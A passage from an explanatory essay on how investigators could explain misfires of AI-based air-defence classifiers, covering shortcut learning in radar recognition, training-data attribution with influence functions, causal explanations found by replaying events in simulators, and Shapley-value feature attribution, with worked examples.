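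Underspecification is a property of the training procedure, but the finished network on the ship is one definite function that investigators can study. They can't deduce which function it is from the training data and the score.

### Shortcuts in radar recognition

Network B relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the object to be recognised. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two cases. Sometimes the shortcut contains information that the object does not. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs came to rely strongly on the ink. A network that ignored the ink would have scored worse on those photographs, so the designers would have had to change the data. In other cases the object alone is enough to predict the right answer, and what the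 network uses depends on chance during training. Designers can then steer the training towards the object without losing accuracy.

High accuracy can hide a shortcut, especially a rare one. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, describe a well-known image collection in which about 20% of the horse pictures had a watermark. When they added watermarks to images in their own experiments, a network's reliance on them barely affected its accuracy.

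The best public test on radar data is Shaya's *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (November 2026). It uses two public datasets from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from a moving radar's echoes. MSTAR shows ten military vehicles and has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. ATRNet-STAR is newer and larger, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

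Shaya made background-only images by setting a square around each vehicle to zero, and vehicle-only images by setting everything outside the square to zero. He trained separate networks on the whole, background-only and vehicle-only images, and tested each on images prepared in the same way. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
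|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR background test, only a frame 16 pixels wide remained of each image, yet the network still identified the missing vehicle almost three times out of four. The blank square was the same size for every vehicle, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. Its position revealed very little, since a network given only the square's position scored 5.2% on ATRNet-STAR.

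In new scenes, removing the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, which suggests that the whole-image network had learned something about the old scenes that misled it in the new ones. But the vehicle-only network had scored 94.7% on held-out images from its training scenes, so the background explains only part of the failure. Some ground also remained visible in the vehicle-only images, because the squares were wider than most of the vehicles.

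Shaya trained a separate network for each type of image, so his background-only scores measure how much information the background contains, not how heavily the whole-image network relied on it. An earlier experiment that he cites, by Belloni and colleagues, comes closer to measuring that reliance. They removed the background clutter from an already trained classifier's test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% they got by masking the vehicle instead.

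A shortcut may not explain that whole drop. A network that has never seen a blank background might fail simply because the image is unfamiliar. Removing clutter can also damage the image of the vehicle. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *IRASNet*, found that a network's accuracy on measured radar images fell from 94% to 70% when they used software to isolate the vehicle and its shadow in both the training and test images. They think the software probably removed useful information as well. Still, the MSTAR results are consistent with each other. A network can recognise the vehicles almost perfectly without their surroundings if it has to, but a network trained on whole images may not learn to do so.

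Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. On whole MSTAR images it scored 99.1%, the same as his main network, which had been pretrained on photographs. On the background alone it scored 79.2%, about six points more than the main network. As with the navy's two networks, equal scores on the standard test hid a difference in how well the networks could exploit the background.

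These experiments concern vehicles on the ground, many of them ordinary cars and trucks. They are a public stand-in for air-defence data, which is mostly classified. Jang and colleagues note that security concerns often restrict access even to measured SAR images. Air-defence radars usually follow moving objects, and their software can also use speed and course, so the percentages would probably differ. But the same kind of shortcut could arise in any recordings where one type of object keeps appearing in one type of setting.

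### Inputs unlike the training data

The drop on new scenes supports the premise that networks err more often on unfamiliar inputs. Shaya found a similar effect for the angle at which the radar looks down. He kept the amount of training data constant and varied the angles. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89% on other images from that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

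The errors were worse when only some vehicles lacked images from the test angle. With a gap of 45 degrees, a network that had seen no vehicle from that angle recognised 22.4% of the test images. When it had seen 30 of the 40 types from that angle, it recognised only 9.0% of the images of the other ten. It labelled 89.5% of those images as one of the 30 types, compared with 75% for uniform guessing. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to treat the look of the angle itself as a clue to the vehicle's identity.

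He calls these errors confident misidentifications, but his figures count the labels the network gave and don't measure its confidence, and the network could not answer "unknown". The practical danger he describes is still real, because the network performed well on the 30 familiar types at that angle and a user would have had little reason to distrust it. A missile defence might have a similar gap if its training data included many hostile drones approaching from the sea and no friendly ones.

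Most misfires can involve ordinary inputs even when the error rate is higher on unusual ones. Suppose a system processes 10,000 tracks, of which 9,900 resemble the training data. If it errs on 1% of those and on 30% of the other 100, it makes 99 errors on ordinary tracks and 30 on unusual ones. Investigators would have to check how unusual the input was before blaming its novelty.

This makes the premise about unusual inputs the weakest of the four, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If identically trained networks can disagree about ordinary photographs, investigators cannot assume they know the rule a network applies even to ordinary tracks.

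### A classifier has no reasons on file

A classifier outputs scores, such as 0.91 for missile, 0.07 for aircraft and 0.02 for bird. Engineers could save the intermediate values, called activations, that it computes to produce those scores. This would give them a record of the calculation, but not of reasons in any ordinary sense, because nobody assigned meanings to the activations. Interpreting them requires a separate method, whose results might be wrong.

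Some designs come closer to recording reasons for their classifications. Concept bottleneck models, which Hinns and Martens discuss, first score a set of human-named concepts and then classify the object from those scores. For example, such a model might record a score of 0.9 for "has wings" before choosing "aircraft". An investigator could use that score, so not every possible design lacks a record of reasons. But the score for wings also comes from learned weights, and the model might have derived it from the background. Hinns and Martens add that concept-based methods typically require special datasets or retraining, and that the concepts may not match human intuition.

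Designers could also attach a second network that writes explanations of the first one's decisions. Those explanations would come from another learned function, which investigators would also have to test.

Nobody can state the rule by which the captain of the *Gettysburg* turned what he saw and heard into an order to fire, so it may seem unfair to ask for a network's rule. People also misreport their reasons, sometimes sincerely, which makes self-reports a poor standard for explanation. But the Navy's investigators could check the captain's account against other evidence, and even a mistaken belief, such as the crew's trust in the IFF system, helped to explain the decision.

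With a classifier, investigators have no such testimony to check, but they can run it on the same input as often as they like, which is impossible with a captain.

### Tracing an error to training examples

Investigators who can't read a network's rule may still be able to find out where it came from. They could delete one training example, retrain the network, and see whether the error disappears. Doing this for every example would take far too long, so statisticians use an estimate called an influence function. Koh and Liang brought it into wider use in machine learning. For a training example *z* and a misjudged case *t*, the influence is

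*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

*L* is the loss, the measure of error on one example. ∇*L*(*z*) lists how the loss on the training example *z* would change if each weight rose slightly, and ∇*L*(*t*) does the same for the misjudged case *t*. The symbol ᵀ means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. *H*, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the average loss over all the training data as the weights change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, reduces the estimated effect of *z* where changing the weights would sharply raise that average loss, and increases it where the average loss would change little.

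The influence estimates how quickly the loss on *t* would change if *z* counted for slightly more in training. Removing *z* from a set of *n* examples reduces its share by 1/*n*, so

change in *L*(*t*) after removing *z* ≈ −*I*(*z*, *t*) / *n*.

The smallest possible model has one weight, *w*. Suppose it gives the score *w* to every fast, low track over the sea. It learns from ten recordings of such tracks, six of missiles with the label 1 and four of aircraft with the label 0. With the loss ½(*w* − label)², training sets *w* to the average label, 0.6. A friendly jet on such a track then scores 0.6, and the system fires at it.

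The loss on the jet is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, and its slope is 0.6. The slope for each missile recording is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and *H* is 1. The influence of one missile recording is −0.6 × 1 × (−0.4) = 0.24, so the formula predicts that removing it would change the loss on the jet by −0.024. If the engineers retrain without it, *w* falls to 5/9 and the loss changes by −0.026. If they remove one aircraft recording instead, the predicted change is +0.036 and the actual change is +0.042. The estimates are close to the retraining results, and they correctly show that the missile recordings increased the model's error on the jet while the aircraft recordings reduced it.

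The method worked well on the hospital model. Koh and Liang picked a child whom the model had misjudged and calculated the influence of every patient in the training data. The four remaining children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. This result comes close to the explanations in the written-rule cases, because it traces the error to a fault in the data and suggests a remedy. But Koh and Liang had planted the fault themselves, and they used a simple model that meets the formula's assumptions that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it.

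Deep networks do not meet these assumptions. Basu and colleagues compared estimated influences with the results of retraining, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a tiny network trained on measurements of flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and 0.51 without it. For a ResNet-50 trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was at most 0.22 with weight decay.

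On ImageNet the correlation was below 0.15, but the comparison there was unreliable because even retraining gave noisy results. When Basu and colleagues continued training with all the images, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. The estimates were usually better for the test image with the highest loss than for a typical one, which is more encouraging for explaining misfires, because a serious misclassification is likely to have a high loss.

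Researchers still disagree about what causes these failures. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the proposed reason for them unclear. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes later work showing that practical influence calculations can estimate something other than the effect of deleting an example and retraining. If so, some of the poor correlations arise because researchers compared the estimates with a quantity the calculations don't estimate.

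Training is also partly random, so training twice on the same data can produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore try to predict how a change in the data would alter the range of models that training might produce. This can help a developer plan the next version, but an investigator needs to know about the particular network in the system that fired.

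*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) addresses this second need. The method fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, which removes the randomness. It then works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's importance would have affected one prediction. To test it, the researchers removed random sets of 1% of the training images from a small image classifier and retrained it. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97. The predictions became less accurate as more of the data was removed, up to 20%.

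The calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must be repeated for each prediction. That is a serious drawback for studying thousands of predictions, but after a misfire only one may matter. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influences on many predictions from a smaller number of these calculations. *GUILD* (2026) applies exact attribution to robots that learn from demonstrations, and calculates how changing each demonstration's weight would affect the robot's performance in a chosen setting. None of these experiments involved a defensive system.

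A developer would also have to prepare for Ilyas and Engstrom's method long before any misfire. An investigator would need the training data, the starting weights, the order of the examples and the code. The training must also be "smooth", meaning that small changes in the importance of the examples cause only small changes in the estimated influences. Many standard training routines are not smooth, though engineers can often construct a smooth version. Training with that version would produce a different network from the one that fired, unless the developer had used it from the beginning. A simpler workaround is to start the analysis from the network as it stood after a few hundred training steps, but this omits the effect of the examples used in those steps.

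Checking an attribution also takes a lot of resources. A list of plausible examples proves little, as *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows for image generators. For a generated picture of skateboarding, every method tested ranked skateboarding scenes at the top, including methods that only compared pictures and ignored the generator. These comparison methods did relatively badly when the researchers removed the selected images to see what changed.

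The reliable way to check an attribution is to retrain the network, which can take many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of 50 training examples that took 2,550 runs because the researchers repeated everything with 50 random seeds. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, have since found a way to score attribution methods with two to five times fewer retrainings. Small changes in the training data can also reorder the rankings, so *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) proposes giving each example a range of possible influence instead of a single number.

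Even a perfect attribution would give a list of training examples, not a rule. Attribution is most informative when a few examples are responsible, like the four children in the hospital data. But a network can learn a background shortcut from thousands of recordings. If every missile in the training data flies over open sea, deleting one recording changes almost nothing, and the most influential examples may look like good pictures of missiles. An investigator who suspects that the network relies on the sea would learn more by changing the background in the recorded scene and running the network again.

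## Finding the cause by replaying the event

Investigators who have the system that fired and the data it received can replay the event. They run the same version of the system on the recorded inputs, either unchanged or with something deliberately altered. If an altered run ends differently, the alteration caused the difference. Replay doesn't require reading the weights, so it works on a neural network as well as on written rules.

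### Causes of a single event

Replay fits the notion of actual causality, which concerns the causes of particular events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts it with general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". A safety engineer might ask whether steep descents tend to cause misfires, whereas an investigator asks whether this aircraft's descent caused this misfire.

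The simplest test for a cause is the but-for test from law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. To apply it, an investigator makes an intervention, which means changing one factor, leaving alone everything that does not depend on it, and seeing what follows.

The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the event. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match. If the fire needed both, removing either one prevents it, so both pass the test. If either was enough, neither passes, because the forest still burns when only one is removed. The test then leads to the absurd conclusion that the fire had no cause.

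The remedy is to change several factors together. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the lightning and the match together are a cause of the fire, and each is part of that cause. Under two earlier definitions he developed with Judea Pearl, each is a cause by itself. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right, and thinks that at most one can show that a definition is useful.

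### Sufficient and necessary explanations

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, October 2026) describes two kinds of explanation that investigators can find by replay. Investigators start with a list *E* of elements that can be present in the scene or absent from it, such as obstacles on a road. For any set *S* of these elements, let *F*(*S*) be 1 if the system repeats the original failure when only the elements in *S* are present, and 0 otherwise. *F*(*E*) = 1 because all the elements were present in the original failure.

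A set *S* is a sufficient explanation if

*F*(*S*) = 1, and *F*(*T*) = 0 for every smaller set *T* within *S*.

It is a necessary explanation if

*F*(*E* − *S*) = 0, and *F*(*E* − *T*) = 1 for every smaller set *T* within *S*,

where *E* − *S* is the original scene without the elements in *S*. To find a sufficient explanation, investigators begin with an empty scene and add elements until the failure returns. To find a necessary one, they begin with the full scene and take elements away until the failure stops. In both cases the set must contain nothing redundant. One failure can have several explanations of each kind, and they can differ in size.

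Engineers who want to reproduce a failure need a sufficient explanation. They can keep the elements in that explanation and vary the rest of the scene to collect more failures of the same kind. This helps when failures are rare and the engineers want to test a repair on more than one. They still have to run each new scene, because an added element may change what the system does.

A sufficient explanation is a poor guide to prevention, because removing all of its elements may leave another set in the scene that is enough to cause the failure. A necessary explanation is a better guide, because it identifies a change after which the failure did not recur.

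### A worked example

Suppose a defensive system fires at any track that descends steeply (D) and either sends no IFF reply (N) or flies through deliberate radio jamming (J). A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder descends steeply through jamming, and the system shoots it down. The investigators do not know the rule, perhaps because the system learned it, but they can replay the event with every combination of the three conditions.

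| Steep descent (D) | No IFF reply (N) | Jamming (J) | System fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | No |

To find the sufficient explanations, they start with none of the conditions and add them. No single condition makes the system fire, and neither do N and J together. The system does fire with D and N or with D and J, so {D, N} and {D, J} are the sufficient explanations. It also fires with all three, but that set is excluded because it contains a redundant condition.

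To find the necessary explanations, they start with all three and see what happens when some are removed. The system does not fire without D, so {D} is one necessary explanation. It still fires without N, because D and J remain, and without J, because D and N remain. Removing both N and J stops it from firing, so {N, J} is the other.

An investigator who stopped at the dead transponder would have found a real fault that is part of a sufficient explanation, but repairing it alone would not have saved this aircraft. The repair is still worth making because it would protect aircraft that descend outside the jamming. In the Tornado shootdown of 2003, by contrast, every condition in the chain was necessary, so a working IFF reply would probably have saved the aircraft.

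The explanation {D} is correct but not much use, because aircraft have to descend to land. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) observes that people tend to blame whatever was abnormal. A commuter who leaves work at the usual time and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic blames the traffic, not the departure time. Investigators can apply a similar judgement by treating the descent as fixed, which leaves {N, J} as the only necessary explanation.

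When the elements are this independent, the necessary explanations are exactly the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition. D is a cause by itself, while N and J are parts of a joint cause. Whether the dead transponder was "the cause" or "part of the cause" depends on the definition of cause, which doesn't change the table of outcomes.

Someone who knew both sufficient explanations could have worked out the necessary ones without further runs, by finding the smallest sets that contain at least one element from each. This shortcut depends on no extra condition ever stopping the system from firing, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network. For example, one more obstacle might make a self-driving car swerve early and miss the one it would otherwise have hit. Investigators also rarely have a complete list of sufficient explanations, so in practice they have to search for necessary and sufficient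 explanations separately.

### Two studies of simulated cars

The public experiments on this method involve cars, not weapons. Researchers at King's College London and Rice University used simulated cars whose neural controllers had learned to steer around obstacles.

In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (June 2026), Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues looked for sufficient explanations of 32 crashes in a simple simulator called LiteRacer. The tracks had 6, 9, 12 or 15 obstacles, with eight crashes at each obstacle count. The car sensed the obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

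The researchers added two rules that would also apply to a missile defence. An explanation could include only obstacles that the car had observed, since one further down the track could not have affected its steering. A rerun counted as the same failure only if the car hit the same obstacle. Without the second rule, an investigator might wrongly attribute a crash to a set of obstacles that produces a different crash.

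The most reliable method was to try every subset of the observed obstacles, but each additional obstacle doubles the number of runs. The program could instead guess which obstacles mattered most. It removed random groups of obstacles, noted which removals changed the crash, and discarded any group that contained a smaller group whose removal also changed it. It then gave each obstacle a "degree of responsibility", equal to 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that included it. In the aircraft example, D would score 1, and N and J would score 1/2 each. The program then added obstacles to an empty track, starting with the highest scores, until the original crash recurred. It could then search this set for a smaller explanation.

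The table gives the median number of runs for each method, with the median size of the explanation in brackets.

| Obstacles | Every subset | Guided, 100 random removals, no last step | Guided, 200 random removals, with last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 (2) | 105 (5) | 237 (2) |
| 9 | 192 (2.5) | 105 (5.5) | 342 (2.5) |
| 12 | 1,024 (3) | 109 (9) | 335 (3) |
| 15 | 1,152 (3) | 109 (9.5) | 399 (3) |

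With the last step, the guided search found an explanation of the smallest possible size for all 32 crashes. It saved runs only on the more crowded tracks; with six or nine obstacles, trying everything took fewer runs. Without the last step, the search was fast, but on the most crowded tracks its explanations included about three times as many obstacles as necessary. A crash that two or three obstacles can reproduce is much easier to think about than one that seems to need nine.

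In the October study, Yaacov and colleagues turned to necessary explanations and used harder cases. They generated 100 crashes on each of 15 kinds of track, 12 in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator. Each scene had 15 to 19 obstacles, all of which the car had observed. The researchers did not let the program remove the obstacle that the car hit, because that would trivially prevent the crash.

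This time the program removed obstacles from the full scene in order of responsibility until the crash changed, then put back any it had not needed to remove. For every kind of track and number of obstacles, it needed fewer runs than an exhaustive search, but the reduction varied widely. The average fell from 264 runs to 60 on one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, but only from 340 to 324 on the curved MetaDrive track with 19. The algorithm always finds a necessary explanation if one exists. When the struck obstacle has to stay, one exists only if the car can avoid that obstacle once enough of the others are gone.

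A necessary explanation only has to stop the system from failing in the same way. Elimelech and colleagues show a run in which removing one obstacle made the car crash elsewhere. A repair that spares one aircraft might likewise cause the system to fire at another, so investigators have to check what else happened in the altered run, not just whether the original misfire disappeared.

### Comparison with other counterfactual methods

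In this literature, a counterfactual is a scene similar to the original but without the failure. Yaacov and colleagues used necessary explanations to find such scenes. They used a third of their runs to find explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. One rival method moved obstacles at random.

*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents a method called DeCaF. It trains a simple model on earlier runs that passed or failed, uses the model to search for small changes that should turn a failure into a pass, and checks each candidate in a simulator.

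In LiteRacer, random search and necessary explanations both succeeded every time, so success rates there say little about the value of the explanations. MetaDrive was more revealing. These are the success rates with 100 runs per crash and 16 to 19 obstacles:

| MetaDrive track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 80–100% | 55–70% | 65–90% |
| Straight | 70–80% | 15–30% | 30–45% |
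| Mixed | 75–90% | 45–65% | 50–75% |

Random search usually did better than DeCaF, so it is the harder baseline for the new method to beat. On the curved track, the new method's lead over random search shrank when the researchers allowed more runs. With 300 runs and 18 obstacles, random search succeeded slightly more often, 90% of the time against 85%. On the straight track, the new method still had a wide lead at 200 runs.

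Necessary explanations also led to smaller changes in nearly every setting. On the mixed MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles and 400 runs, the average distance from the original scene was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for DeCaF and 0.29 for random search. A smaller change shows an investigator more clearly what went wrong. With 19 obstacles, the method took 7 to 19 minutes per crash, about the same as random search, while DeCaF took 8 to 25.

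The comparison may not be entirely fair to DeCaF. Yaacov and colleagues used the version with the best success rate in the original tests, but Ghazal and colleagues found that a different version gave the best balance between success and causal precision. They also designed DeCaF for a different kind of input, signals that vary over time. In their example, a simulated car's engine exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute, and DeCaF finds that changing the throttle at two points and the brake at one would have prevented this. It then derives a condition from such cases, such as keeping the throttle at or below 54.5 during the first seven seconds.

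Results of that kind would be useful after a misfire because many conditions are matters of degree. "The system would not have fired if the descent had been two degrees shallower" is more informative than "the descent mattered". It is also closer to a written criterion, which a learned component lacks. But such a statement summarises only the cases the search found, so investigators would have to test it on others before treating it as the system's rule.

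### What a replay needs

Investigators can replay the event only if the operator saved the raw sensor data and the exact weights the system was using when it fired. Even a copy trained in the same way may produce different outputs. If the learned component worked on radar images and the operator saved only the resulting tracks, investigators have no input to run it on.

A machine's behavior depends on its internal state as well as the data it receives. If investigators had recorded the radar data at Dhahran and replayed them on a Patriot computer they had just switched on, its clock would have started from zero and it would have tracked the Scud. They might then have concluded that the software was sound. Investigators should therefore replay the event unaltered before they try any changes. If this replay does not reproduce the misfire, something relevant is missing from the recording, or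 the system behaves randomly.

Altered replays are harder because they require data that no sensor recorded. Changing "no IFF reply" to "valid reply" may mean editing only one field, but removing the jamming means working out what the radar would have received without it. A change may also affect everything that follows, since a radar that detects something different may scan somewhere else next. To account for these later effects, investigators need a simulator that reproduces the sensors, the surroundings and the system's own actions.

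A simulator may not be accurate enough. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites several studies in which different driving simulators gave inconsistent results for the same test. It proposes running tests in more than one simulator and trusting results more when the simulators agree. Militaries already have simulators to build on. Ghazal and colleagues mention Model One, a US Air Force project that combines 50 military simulations in one framework, although its purpose is testing.

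More realistic simulations also take longer to run. The October experiments took roughly one to three seconds per run. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that scenarios in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, took about 13 minutes on average. At that speed, 400 runs one after another would take more than three and a half days. This is practical for an investigation of one accident, particularly with several computers, but perhaps not for every event and every possible set of elements.

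### Choosing the elements

Investigators who replay an event can only find causes among the factors they vary. In the aircraft example, suppose nobody thinks of the jamming, so it stays in every run. The system then fires whenever the aircraft descends steeply, with or without an IFF reply, and {D} is both the only sufficient explanation and the only necessary one. The investigators would rule out the transponder as a cause and never learn about the jamming, even though every run was accurate.

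According to Halpern and Hitchcock, what happens after an intervention is an objective fact that anyone can check, but the choice of variables is partly subjective. For example, after a serious road accident, an engineer may point to the design of the road, an educator to the driver's training, and a sociologist to the pub nearby. Each may be right about what would have prevented the crash. Halpern and Pearl had already written in *Causes and Explanations* that the choice depends partly on the purpose of the model. Some choices are still better than others, and Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to justify theirs, as a lawyer must in court.

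In the two car studies, the elements were obstacles, while the shape of the track and the controller stayed fixed. If investigators of a misfire also kept the system fixed, their explanations could include only facts about the aircraft and its surroundings. Replaying the Tornado shootdown this way would have implicated the descent and the silent transponder, but it could not have shown that the criteria were too broad, as the RAF board found. Investigators should therefore also vary the firing threshold, the software version and the time the crew had to decide, especially if the manufacturer's employees choose the elements.

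### When the same input gives different results

Both car studies assume that the system does the same thing every time it is given the same scene, but many systems vary from run to run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) covers three that do: software that assigns lifts to passengers, a small rover that steers by camera, and a robot arm whose control model starts from random noise.

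The rover, which has a neural controller, behaves differently from run to run partly because of timing. The computer takes slightly longer to process an image on some runs than on others, so the next image shows the track from a slightly different place, and the paths drift apart. Communication delays and small differences in the simulated physics have similar effects. An air-defence system that depends on the timing of radar echoes could vary in the same way, even if its network always gives the same output for the same input.

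When results vary between runs, one run proves little. Valle and colleagues wanted to shorten a failing test as far as possible, for instance by starting the rover closer to where it left the track. They normally ran each important candidate for the shortened test 30 times and compared how often the failure occurred. On one circuit, shortened tests based on 10 repetitions reproduced the failure only 56% of the time on average, compared with 100% for those based on 30. The search took about two hours with 10 repetitions, more than three with 30 and about twelve with 40. With 50, it could take longer than a day.

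The results also varied between searches. For each of three algorithms on each of three circuits, ten searches gave ten shortened tests of different lengths. An investigator who searched only once could not have seen this variation.

The shortened tests generally reproduced the failure more often than the originals, probably because random effects had fewer chances to change the outcome. This helps engineers find a fault, but it also means the failure rate in a shortened test can be higher than the likelihood of the misfire in the real event.

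If the system behaves randomly, replays can only estimate how often it misfires under given conditions. Suppose it fires in 12 of 30 replays with jamming and in 3 of 30 without. Jamming seems to raise the chance of a misfire from about 10% to about 40%, but nobody can say whether this particular aircraft would have survived without jamming. The rates are also uncertain, since the standard error of the 40% is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. Replays can miss rare misfires entirely, and one that occurs in 5% of runs has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of not appearing in 30 replays.

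### Conditions without a mechanism

Even a perfect replay shows only which conditions mattered, not how the system used them. The system in the worked example could have been built in two ways. Version 1 checks for an IFF reply first and fires at a descending track as soon as it finds none. Version 2 checks for jamming first. Both produce the same table of outcomes, and therefore the same explanations, but the missing reply triggered the shot in version 1 and the jamming triggered it in version 2.

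Philosophers illustrate this problem with a story about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. As Halpern explains, a model that contains only the two throws and the broken bottle can't be used to determine whose throw broke it. The model needs another variable for whose rock hit. In a system with written rules, a log of which check ran would supply that variable. A network has no labelled checks, so investigators would have to look for something equivalent in its activations.

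The navy's network B, which mistook aircraft over the sea for missiles, presents a similar difficulty. Replaying the misfire with land in place of the sea would show that the sea mattered, but not whether the network had responded to the texture of the waves, the brightness of the echo or the absence of buildings. Treating these as separate elements would narrow down the cause, but each new element doubles the number of possible combinations, and 20 elements give more than a million.

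## Feature attribution: scoring the inputs behind a decision

Investigators cannot replay a misfire with every combination of pixels in a radar image, because even a small 100-by-100 image has 10,000 pixels. Feature attribution needs far fewer runs. It scores how much each input, such as a pixel, a track's speed or a missing IFF reply, contributed to one output. The scores are easy to produce and look like an explanation, but they are harder to interpret.

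### What a score claims

Suppose a network's output for "missile" is 0.9 on the track the system fired at and 0.2 on a typical harmless track. An attribution method might divide the difference of 0.7 into 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for descent and −0.1 for the shape of the echo. The negative score means the shape of the echo lowered the output for "missile".

The harmless track is the baseline, the input the method compares against. The 0.5 is speed's share of the difference between these two tracks, and a different baseline might give speed a different share. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that all of them rely on assumptions of this kind. They also warn that most attributions are not causal effects of the kind that a replay reveals.

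### Shapley values for the lost aircraft

The best-known scores come from game theory, where Shapley values divide the proceeds of a joint project among the partners. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to machine learning under the name SHAP. Let *F*(*S*) be the output when the inputs in the set *S* have their actual values and the rest are absent. With *n* inputs, the score of input *i* is

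*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*F*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *F*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in it. In words, the method adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders.

The earlier friendly-aircraft example is small enough to work through by hand. The system fires when it detects a steep descent (D) together with either a missing IFF reply (N) or jamming (J). All three were present, and the baseline has none of them.

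| Order in which the conditions are added | Condition that makes the system fire |
|---|---|
| D, N, J | N |
| D, J, N | J |
| N, D, J | D |
| N, J, D | D |
| J, D, N | D |
| J, N, D | D |

The descent triggers the shot in four of the six orders, so it scores 2/3. The missing reply and the jamming each score 1/6. The scores add up to 1, the difference between firing and not firing.

Other baselines give other scores for the same shot:

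| Baseline | Descent | No IFF reply | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three conditions | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Jamming only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steep descent only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three rows are correct, but they use different baselines. The first compares the aircraft with one flying level in clear air and answering IFF challenges, the second with one flying level through the same jamming, and the third with one making an ordinary landing. An investigator's finding that the descent was "the most important factor" is incomplete unless it names the baseline.

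Even with the baseline fixed, the ranking does not show what would have prevented the shot. Imagine a second system that fires at any track that descends steeply, and also at any track that combines a missing reply with jamming. Its Shapley values for this aircraft, with none of the conditions in the baseline, are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. But the two systems respond differently when investigators remove conditions from the scene:

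| Removed from the scene | First system: D and (N or J) | Second system: D or (N and J) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fires | Fires |
| Descent | Does not fire | Fires |
| IFF failure and jamming | Does not fire | Fires |
| Descent and IFF failure | Does not fire | Does not fire |

A shallower descent would have saved the aircraft from the first system but not from the second. The sufficient explanations for one system are exactly the necessary explanations for the other, and the scores do not distinguish between the two systems.

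Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores plus a base value, used when no inputs are known, sum to the model's output. An absent input scores zero. An input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs. These are reasonable rules for dividing credit, but none of them is about whether changing an input would have prevented the misfire.

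Shapley values also depend on how the method fills in absent inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined *F*(*S*) as the average output over cases that share the known inputs. Because this average is hard to calculate, they often assumed that the inputs were independent. This assumption matters when inputs are correlated, as they were for the navy's network B, which relied on the background.

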